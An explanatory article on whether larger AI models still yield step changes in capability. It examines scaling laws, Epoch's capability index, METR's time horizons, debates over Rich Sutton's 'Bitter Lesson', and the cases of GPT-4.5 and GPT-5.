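# Do larger AI models still bring step changes in capability? The evidence, and the bitter lesson in the argument over scale

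## What a step change is and how it is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Today's frontier models are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks with tools. For years, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made successive generations larger and used more computation on them. People in the field disagree about whether larger models still bring jumps in ability, or whether the gains are shrinking or now come from something other than size. Both sides cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge.

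A step change is a gain in capability clearly larger than the existing trend predicts for the time elapsed. Claiming one requires a trend to compare with and a scale on which to measure the gain. Both are harder to find than the confident tone of the debate suggests.

### Where a model's ability comes from

Developers use computation to train a model, and customers use more when they run it. Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest phase, in which the model learns from a very large body of data to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of a word. Further training then turns this predictor into a usable assistant. Part of that work teaches the model to imitate good answers. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed.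 Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in all of this training.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model performs when someone uses it. Reasoning models use much more of it because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced these models with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024.

Developers sell their models in tiers of size and price. Anthropic's tiers were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus until 2026, when it added a larger one, Mythos, above Opus. OpenAI sold GPT-5 alongside mini and nano versions, and GPT-5.6 as Sol, Terra and Luna. The companies seldom publish the models' sizes. A new top-tier model may also have had better data, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute than the model below it, so a jump in capability that arrives with a new tier is weak evidence that size caused it.

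### The scaling law

Pretraining has an exact measure, the loss. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually follows had probability *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over text held out from training. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model gave probability 1 to every token that actually followed.

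Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss falls along a regular curve as model size, data and training compute grow, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. In its simple form:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−α)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect predictor would sometimes miss which of several sensible words a writer chose. The constant sets how much avoidable error lies above the floor, and it depends on the method and the data. The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly the avoidable error shrinks as compute grows. Each doubling of compute multiplies the avoidable error by 2^(−α), so the error falls by the same proportion each time but by a smaller absolute amount.

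A model's place on the curve depends on its training data as well as its size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Gopher had 280 billion. Chinchilla used the same training compute but outperformed Gopher because it learned from about four times as much data.

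The formula has no jumps built into it, so loss falls smoothly if compute grows at a steady rate. A developer that raises compute far more than usual in one release moves further along the same curve at once, which can look like a step to outsiders. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute, shifts the curve itself. The formula also covers only prediction error. Most of the dispute over step changes is about how a small fall in loss turns into working code or a correct proof, which the formula does not describe.

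### Three claims in one phrase

"Step change" can mean a level shift, a one-time jump after which progress continues at the old rate and the field stays some months ahead of its old schedule. It can also mean a slope change, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, so the lead over the old schedule keeps growing.

Other people mean the sudden appearance of an ability, when a new model can do a task that smaller or earlier models always fail. The research group METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, recorded a clear example in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). On one machine-learning research task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, succeeded in every one. A model can make a leap like this on one task while making only an ordinary gain overall, and researchers dispute whether such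 leaps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring.

Level shifts and slope changes look the same on the day a model comes out. Take an invented example. An index of capability has been rising by 15 points a year. Two months after the last record a new model gains 8 points, where the trend predicts 2.5. Suppose that there was a one-off jump of *J* points and that the rate is now *s* points a year. Two months are a sixth of a year, so the observation says only that

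*J* + *s*/6 = 8

This single equation can't determine both the size of the jump and the new rate. A jump of 5.5 points with the old rate of 15 satisfies it, as does a jump of 3 points with a doubled rate of 30, or no jump with a new rate of 48. The table shows how many points each explanation predicts later models will gain over the last record before the jump.

| Months since the earlier record (invented figures) | Old trend | Level shift only | Some of each | Slope change only |
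|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 10.5 | 13 | 16 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 13 | 18 | 24 |
| 12 | 15 | 20.5 | 33 | 48 |

Scores from later models will show whether the change was a level shift, a slope change or a mix of the two, if developers keep releasing models and the measurement is precise enough. After a level shift, scores stay 5.5 points above the old trend line, while after a slope change the gap widens. If each score has an error of about 3 points either way, a level shift and a mixed change are still hard to tell apart at four months, but at twelve months they are 12.5 points apart.

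Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, applied this caution to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of Anthropic's new tier. He called it a single data point, and noted that an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might be unable to sustain, could account for it. That would make it a level shift. By November 2026 more data had arrived. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that Anthropic's public models alone allowed a reading of one step at Mythos with no change of rate, but argued that the unreleased models METR had examined by then ruled it out. METR put the rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier one, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

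### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is a poor basis for a trend because models soon approach the maximum score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the useful life of a benchmark at one to three years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how scores rose on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but later models gained little, with GPT-4o at 88.7% and GPT-4.1 at 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Someone who watched only MMLU would have seen progress nearly stop in 2023.

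The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method resembles the scoring of an IQ test. It gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and predicts that

expected score = σ(steepness × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. Models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so that GPT-4 and a model of 2026 can stand on one scale even if they share few tests. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

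Some differences between models illustrate the scale. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5 mini scored 4 points below GPT-5, which was released the same day. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more inference compute on each answer, scored 3 points above GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest-scoring of the three GPT-5.6 models, reached 156.2 in July 2026, matching the record GPT-5.3 Codex had set in February. Release date can therefore matter as much as tier, so a fair test of what a larger tier adds compares models of about the same age.

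By Epoch's current figures, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, gave about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. The rate roughly doubled in both analyses, but the figures differ because the older one splits the data by date and starts in December 2021, while the newer one splits it by type of model and starts with GPT-4.

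To test whether this was a jump, a faster trend or both, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best overall was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may not be general.

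Epoch draws a band around the index's trend line that should contain the next record-setting model nine times in ten, which gives a rough standard for what counts as surprising. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the trend was at 162.0 and the band ran from 158.9 to 166.9, so a model had to beat the trend by about 5 points to land above the band. Fable 5 scored 162.5. All thirteen reasoning models that have set a record since September 2024 lie inside the band, but this is a lenient test because Epoch fitted the line to those same models. The data set also has no score for Claude Mythos Preview.

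The ECI's weaknesses follow from how it is built. Epoch refits the whole statistical model whenever new results arrive, so an old AI model's score can change without a retest. An AI model needs only four benchmark results to be included. Developers can inflate their scores by training towards well-known benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its field. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, wider than five months of progress at the current rate. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that the index assumes ten points mean the same at 100 as at 140, much as IQ does. The essay also suggests that the acceleration of 2024 may be an artefact common to the ECI and METR's time horizon. This suggestion has some merit, because both measures favour tasks that a program can mark, so their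 agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon has units that anyone can understand. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For every model METR fits a curve of the form

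chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

in which *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks. It does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that models usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

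The measurement is least reliable for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest are estimates. No task exceeds 30 hours. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the results no longer constrain the far end of the curve. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it marked all values above 16 hours as unreliable.

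METR's revisions have changed both its estimates for individual models and the overall trend. With the new tasks, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the models themselves had not changed. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

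METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on such choices. The estimate is 12 hours, with an interval that Lee reports as 5 to 66 hours. METR found that it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when the publicly available tasks are excluded. When METR refitted the curve as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though that is a strictly better performance. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and push its midpoint towards longer tasks. Older models have wide intervals too. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models are fifteen months apart and obviously differ in ability.

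On METR's chart, Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released only two months earlier. When Epoch launched the ECI, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 points. But Opus 4.6 scored only 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the ECI (155.0 against 153.3), close to the gain of about 2 points that the trend predicts over the eight weeks between them.

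## Rich Sutton's essay and the rival readings of it

Scores like these show how large a gain was, but not what caused it or whether the next model will bring another. On those questions, people on both sides of the argument turn to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay of about a thousand words. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He wrote the essay before large language models dominated the field, and it does not discuss them.

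### The historical argument

Sutton argues that general methods work best in the long run, by a large margin, because they can use growing amounts of computation. Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, points out that the essay's opening sentence omits the alternative to these methods, which is built-in human knowledge.

His first example is chess. In 1997 a program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by using special hardware to search enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had tried instead to use human understanding of the game. They replied that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and not how people played. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search, and Sutton writes that this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once others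 applied search at scale. Learning also mattered in Go, where programs played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how a game is likely to end from a given position.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did far more computation and relied less on what linguists knew. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on human knowledge. Computer vision also began with hand-designed features, such as edges and simple geometric shapes, before neural networks learned better ones from images.

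The underlying cause, Sutton says, is the exponentially falling cost of computation. If the price halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. A researcher planning a single project treats the available computation as fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Researchers could in principle both add knowledge and develop methods that use more computation, but Sutton says that in practice time spent on one is taken from the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

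Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. Search uses computation to examine options before making a choice, and learning uses it to improve the system from data or experience. Pretraining is learning, while a reasoning model that tries several approaches before it answers is closer to search. Sutton adds that researchers should build in only the methods for finding structure in the world, because that structure is endlessly complex. He wants agents that "can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered.

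### From the long run to the next model

Sutton gives no rate of progress in the essay. His examples span decades, while frontier developers now release models months or even weeks apart. He writes that "breakthrough progress" eventually arrives, but in his examples it comes when a field changes its method. He does not claim that a breakthrough will come each time the same system is made larger, or that any single architecture is enough.

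An invented example shows the difference between the two claims. Suppose a hand-built system levels off at 50 points on some test, while a general method gains 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The general method eventually overtakes the hand-built system and stays ahead, as Sutton describes. But its score never jumps if compute grows at a steady rate, and it would stay ahead even if it leveled off at 60.

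The conclusion that the next larger model will be a step change requires several premises beyond those in Sutton's essay. One is that large language models are the kind of general method Sutton means, which he doubts. Another is that the next model will use much more compute than the trend implies. Falling prices add compute gradually, so a sudden increase requires a developer to decide to spend more, and the essay doesn't discuss budgets.

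The extra compute must also produce a large gain in ability. Under the scaling law with an illustrative exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the avoidable error. Whether that reduction means a slightly better chatbot or a system that can finish a week's programming depends on how lower error translates into ability, which Sutton's history doesn't show.

Finally, there must be no shortage of anything else, and search and learning must still improve results on the task. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts Sutton's insight but asks which problems resemble the ones that search and learning have solved, and what researchers should do about the others if present methods run into diminishing returns. These limits matter more for forecasting the next model than the past seventy years of successes.

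A model release, whether disappointing or spectacular, therefore neither refutes nor confirms the bitter lesson. A counterexample would be a system built around human knowledge that stayed ahead of general methods as compute grew.

### Larger models, or anything that absorbs compute

Many readers nevertheless take the essay as support for ever larger language models. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge states this view most boldly. It says scale was the main reason for GPT-2's ability to write sensible text, GPT-4's mathematics and code, and GPT-6's work on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Its author had already claimed GPT-4 and Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, as victories for the lesson in two articles that Cook lists.

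This account combines several changes that happened at once. Reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning and extra inference compute, arrived between GPT-4 and GPT-6. The newsletter's recipe for success includes more data and more compute as well as bigger models. If "scale" covers all of these, the claim may well be true, but it doesn't show what model size alone contributed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the broader view. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in February 2026, he said that his "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" of 2017 was basically the same as Sutton's. It holds that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven factors. These include raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that can go on scaling, such as predicting the next token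 or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning. The other two concern numerical stability, which keeps a very large training run from breaking down.

On this reading, a jump caused by reinforcement learning counts for the bitter lesson as much as one caused by a larger pretraining run. Amodei said that pretraining was still bringing gains and that Anthropic saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning across a wide variety of tasks. Performance there is log-linear in training time:

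score = constant + gain × log(training time)

Each doubling of training adds the same number of points, so this curve has no built-in jumps either. There is less outside evidence for it than for pretraining. Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the older ones, and Amodei cited results that other companies had released on mathematics contests.

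Someone can be nearly certain that more compute will bring success in the long run and still not know how much of it to buy this year. Amodei, for example, gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. In the same interview, Fortune (2026) reported, he explained that Anthropic spends more cautiously than its rivals because even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

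### Sutton on language models

Sutton's own reading is the least favorable to today's models. In *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, the podcaster Patel asked him about the people who use his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it an interesting question whether these models are a case of the lesson at all. He said they plainly use massive computation and will scale up to the limits of the internet, but they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another of the losing methods in the history his essay recounts.

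Sutton's complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas a reinforcement learner acts, observes the result and receives a reward, which gives it a standard for judging one action better than another. He argued that a language model in normal use lacks both a goal and this kind of feedback. Patel objected that a language model does make predictions, about the next token, and that training corrects it when they are wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, and that predicting it is different from predicting how the world will respond.

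Patel then objected that developers already apply reinforcement learning to language models, and that one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, such as finding a proof. But he regards this as closer to computation and planning than to learning about the physical world, where a system has to discover the consequences of its actions.

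The disagreement narrows to whether human text is a good place to start. Patel suggested that most supporters of scaling also expect future compute to go mainly into learning from experience, and want a language model only as the foundation. Sutton said that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but always had been in practice because people get locked into it. He admitted that he was speculating about the psychology. He pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and similar games, which improved on its Go program AlphaGo by learning without human knowledge. That example supports him only in part, because AlphaGo could already beat any human player and its starting point did not stop DeepMind from building something better.

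Sutton's written argument leaves more room for a mixture. He wrote it five months earlier with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, say that the useful human data in mathematics, coding and science is approaching a limit, and that progress from imitating such data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no figure for the slowdown. They want agents that:

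- learn over months or years instead of in short conversations;
- act and observe through more than text;
- receive rewards from measurable results, such as exam scores or heart rate, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer;
- plan with their own predictions of what an action will cause.

Yet their main example of the new era began with human work. AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose language model learned problem-solving methods through reinforcement learning. They say the transition may already have started, even for language models. This is considerably closer to Patel's position than what Sutton said in the interview.

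Learning from experience also complicates the original argument about cheap computation. Software can check a proof in moments, so more computers mean more experience, but a drug trial takes as long as the body needs to respond. Silver and Sutton mention that this delay could slow AI that improves itself. It is also a reason to expect slower gains from compute where AI has to learn from physical experiments.

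Patel put a version of Sutton's criticism to Amodei. He asked why developers would need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built environments to teach the models ordinary office software if the models had the core of human learning. Amodei answered that the aim is to make the models generalise, not to cover every skill. He recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other text, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a broad selection of web pages and began to generalise. He expects the same of reinforcement learning as it expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

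He did concede that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of tokens when a person never sees trillions of words. He guessed that this probably doesn't matter, because pretraining does part of the work that evolution did for the human brain, and a trained model adapts well to what it reads in a long prompt. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical response to Sutton, similarly suggests that a whole system could learn continually even if the language model inside it stays fixed. These answers don't show that such a workaround would match an agent that really keeps learning, but they are reasons not to conclude that a model is a dead end just because it is fixed.

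Sutton is also less attached to his lesson than many who quote it. Near the end of the interview he called it an empirical observation about seventy years of history and said it need not hold for the next seventy.

### Brooks's objection

The first prominent attack on the essay came within a week and already included the idea that training data is human knowledge in another form. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that Sutton had counted only one kind of human effort. People no longer wrote rules for recognising a stop sign, but they assembled millions of images and labelled them with what they wanted the system to learn. They also designed the network and the training procedure. Brooks called this a sleight of hand that moves the intellectual work somewhere else. The same complaint now applies to the experts whom AI companies pay to write training material and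 the engineers who build a harness around a model.

His clearest case was the convolutional neural network, which was behind the great successes in image labelling. Its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He estimated that learning this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. These networks still lacked other useful knowledge. People know that a stop sign is red even in odd light, but one network intended for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign when it had a few pieces of tape on it.

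Sutton's essay says that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain invariances, so he never claimed that designers build in nothing. A reader who replied under Brooks's post thought both men were right and suggested a useful test of built-in knowledge, which is whether it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Convolution passes because it assumes that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and more images will never show otherwise. A list of rules for good chess moves fails once a strong program finds a good move that breaks them. The reader also expected the best systems always to combine engineered knowledge with brute force.

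Brooks correctly warned that only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs. He also called this an unsustainable way to make further progress, but larger models kept improving for years afterwards. His most awkward point for Sutton was that Moore's law was slowing, with some computer architects reporting that the time it took for computation on a single chip to double was growing from one year towards twenty. If computation stops getting cheaper, developers need larger budgets to make further gains, and Sutton's reason for expecting general methods to keep winning becomes much weaker.

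Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, argued that both camps had confused the measure with the goal. Researchers once chose chess because they believed a machine could master it only by thinking as people do. A machine then won by search, which showed that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. Bailey saw no such problem where the test is the task people want done, as in speech recognition. A jump on a benchmark calls for the same caution, because it may be real and large and still be weak evidence of progress on the work the benchmark was supposed to represent.

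### Is scale enough?

The best-known sceptics of scale mostly ask whether enlarging present systems will ever produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people across almost all intellectual work. A person can answer no and still expect the next model to beat the trend.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, comes closest to addressing both. He told Patel in November 2025 that new research ideas had driven the field from 2012 until about 2020 and scaling had driven it since then. Now, he thought, it was time for research again, "just with big computers". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thought that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what the models can do. With the illustrative exponent used earlier, a hundredfold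 increase in compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, which is consistent with his judgement but doesn't prove it. Some readers took him to mean that progress would stop. The Decoder (2025) reported his clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

Transformer's 2026 news article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. He thinks a system needs a better internal model of how the world works. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, has argued since at least 2022 that scaling will not produce AGI and that researchers need new architectures.

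Around March 2026, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus announced that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had come round to this view. The remarks Marcus quotes are weaker than his title. Altman said he would bet that there was another architecture still to be found. He expected it to bring as big a gain over transformers, the network design behind today's language models, as transformers had brought over LSTMs, the older design they displaced. Someone can expect a better architecture without conceding that the present one has reached its limits. A design that made better use of more compute would also fit Sutton's history.

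Marcus adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and several other executives to his list of doubters. He counts Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a Meta model as further signs of lost faith in scaling. Both could just as easily reflect trouble inside the companies.

### The companies betting on other methods

Some sceptics have raised large sums to build an alternative. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025, although outsiders knew little about its work. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which intends to pursue learning from experience. According to a post on a personal website, also called *Era of Experience* (2026), the company's first funding round was reportedly about $1 billion, which would be a record for a European start-up.

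LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which predict the results of an action. His approach, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what a system sees into an abstract summary and makes predictions about that summary instead of about every pixel or word. An agent could then try out actions in its own model before it acts. Transformer reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2, one version of this design, moved specific objects on command although it had never seen them. This is a sign of generalisation, but planning of this kind still works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

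Learning from experience isn't necessarily efficient either. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. The Transformer article's author was ready for a driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice. The article concludes that language models may reach AGI, whatever that term turns out to mean, before any of the alternatives matures.

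## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: the larger model that set no record

Doubts about larger pretraining runs reached the press in November 2024. The Information reported that improvement in the GPT models was slowing, that OpenAI was developing new techniques to compensate, and that Google was making changes after similar difficulties. The report was about a model code-named Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion was better than GPT-4 with language but not consistently better at programming, and the overall gain was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

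Orion reportedly matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training. The scaling law suggests that the other 80% could still add a lot, although Dataconomy (2024) concluded that it was unlikely to. If the full run used ten times GPT-4's compute, the first 20% used twice GPT-4's compute, and the rest of the run multiplied that by five. Each doubling of compute removes the same proportion of the avoidable error, so about 70% of the expected gain over GPT-4 was still to come (log 5 ÷ log 10). This estimate is rough because the law describes finished runs, but matching GPT-4 so early was not a sign of failure.

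People at OpenAI disputed the gloomy reading too. In a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, one insisted that training larger models for longer was "absolutely still a thing", and that reasoning models such as o1 had added inference compute as a second way to scale.

### GPT-4.5 against smaller models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it OpenAI's "largest and best model for chat yet", but according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025), the company declined to give its size or training compute. Outside experts guessed that it had 4 or 5 trillion parameters, compared with up to 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 (Fortune, 2025).

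GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Xataka On compared this with $15 and $60 for o1, and $2.50 and $10 for what it called GPT-4, apparently the newer GPT-4o. Sam Altman described GPT-4.5 as "giant" and "expensive". Quartz reported that he also said OpenAI had run out of GPUs, the chips that train and run these models, and could not yet offer GPT-4.5 to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan.

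OpenAI published the following scores at launch. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o reasons at length before answering, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, does.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
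| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table, by a wide margin on factual questions and mathematics. It scored far below o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in mathematics and on SWE-bench, but did three times as well on the freelance programming jobs. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of request.

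OpenAI's own documents conflicted on how significant GPT-4.5 was. The announcement ended by claiming that every new order of magnitude of compute brings "novel capabilities". OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released the same day, described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and rated it below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. METR tested an earlier version and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, with results between those of GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI later removed the "not a frontier model" sentence from the card, as Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* pointed out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, shared the philosopher Toby Ord's objection to applying that label to the largest model OpenAI had ever trained. The label is defensible if "frontier" refers to capability, since GPT-4.5 never set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where o1 had already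 reached 142.7 in December 2024.

Altman had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", though he found "a magic to it". Many early users ranked it below the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 in mathematics, coding and logic. OpenAI had not committed to keeping the model in its API for developers, and in April 2025 it announced that it would end API access on 14 July, less than five months after launch.

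### What the extra compute bought

GPT-4.5 would contradict the scaling law only if it performed worse than the law predicts for its compute, so customers' disappointment doesn't show that the law failed. OpenAI did not publish the compute, but Epoch AI estimated it from the hardware, using satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate of the cluster there. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days.

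An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a common assumption, one chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Epoch's ranges then give:

- at the low end, 40,000 chips × 90 days ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP;
- at the high end, 100,000 chips × 165 days ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, so GPT-4.5 used between 6 and 27 times as much. A tenfold increase falls within that range and matches what OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team was aiming for. In remarks transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, Tootoonchian explained that no single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to spread the training over several.

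The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used the tenfold figure to check GPT-4.5 against the trend. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months. Because the models were so close in age, differences between them should come mostly from compute. tmychow took the relation between their compute and benchmark scores and extended it upwards from GPT-4 to predict GPT-4.5's scores, which the model matched or beat.

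Epoch's list of large models offers some evidence the other way. It lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure apparently inferred from benchmark scores. If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 scored like a model with half its compute or less. But inferring compute from scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than the low end of that gap. Neither check is precise enough to show that the curve bent, and the training losses that OpenAI published in 2026 are better evidence.

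### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each whole-numbered GPT model until then had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

Epoch could base its estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute on a known cluster, but it inferred GPT-5's mainly from the money, time and methods OpenAI had available. Its conclusion is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch thought that GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear whether a larger model's compute should count toward a smaller model's total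 if the larger one wrote some of its training data.

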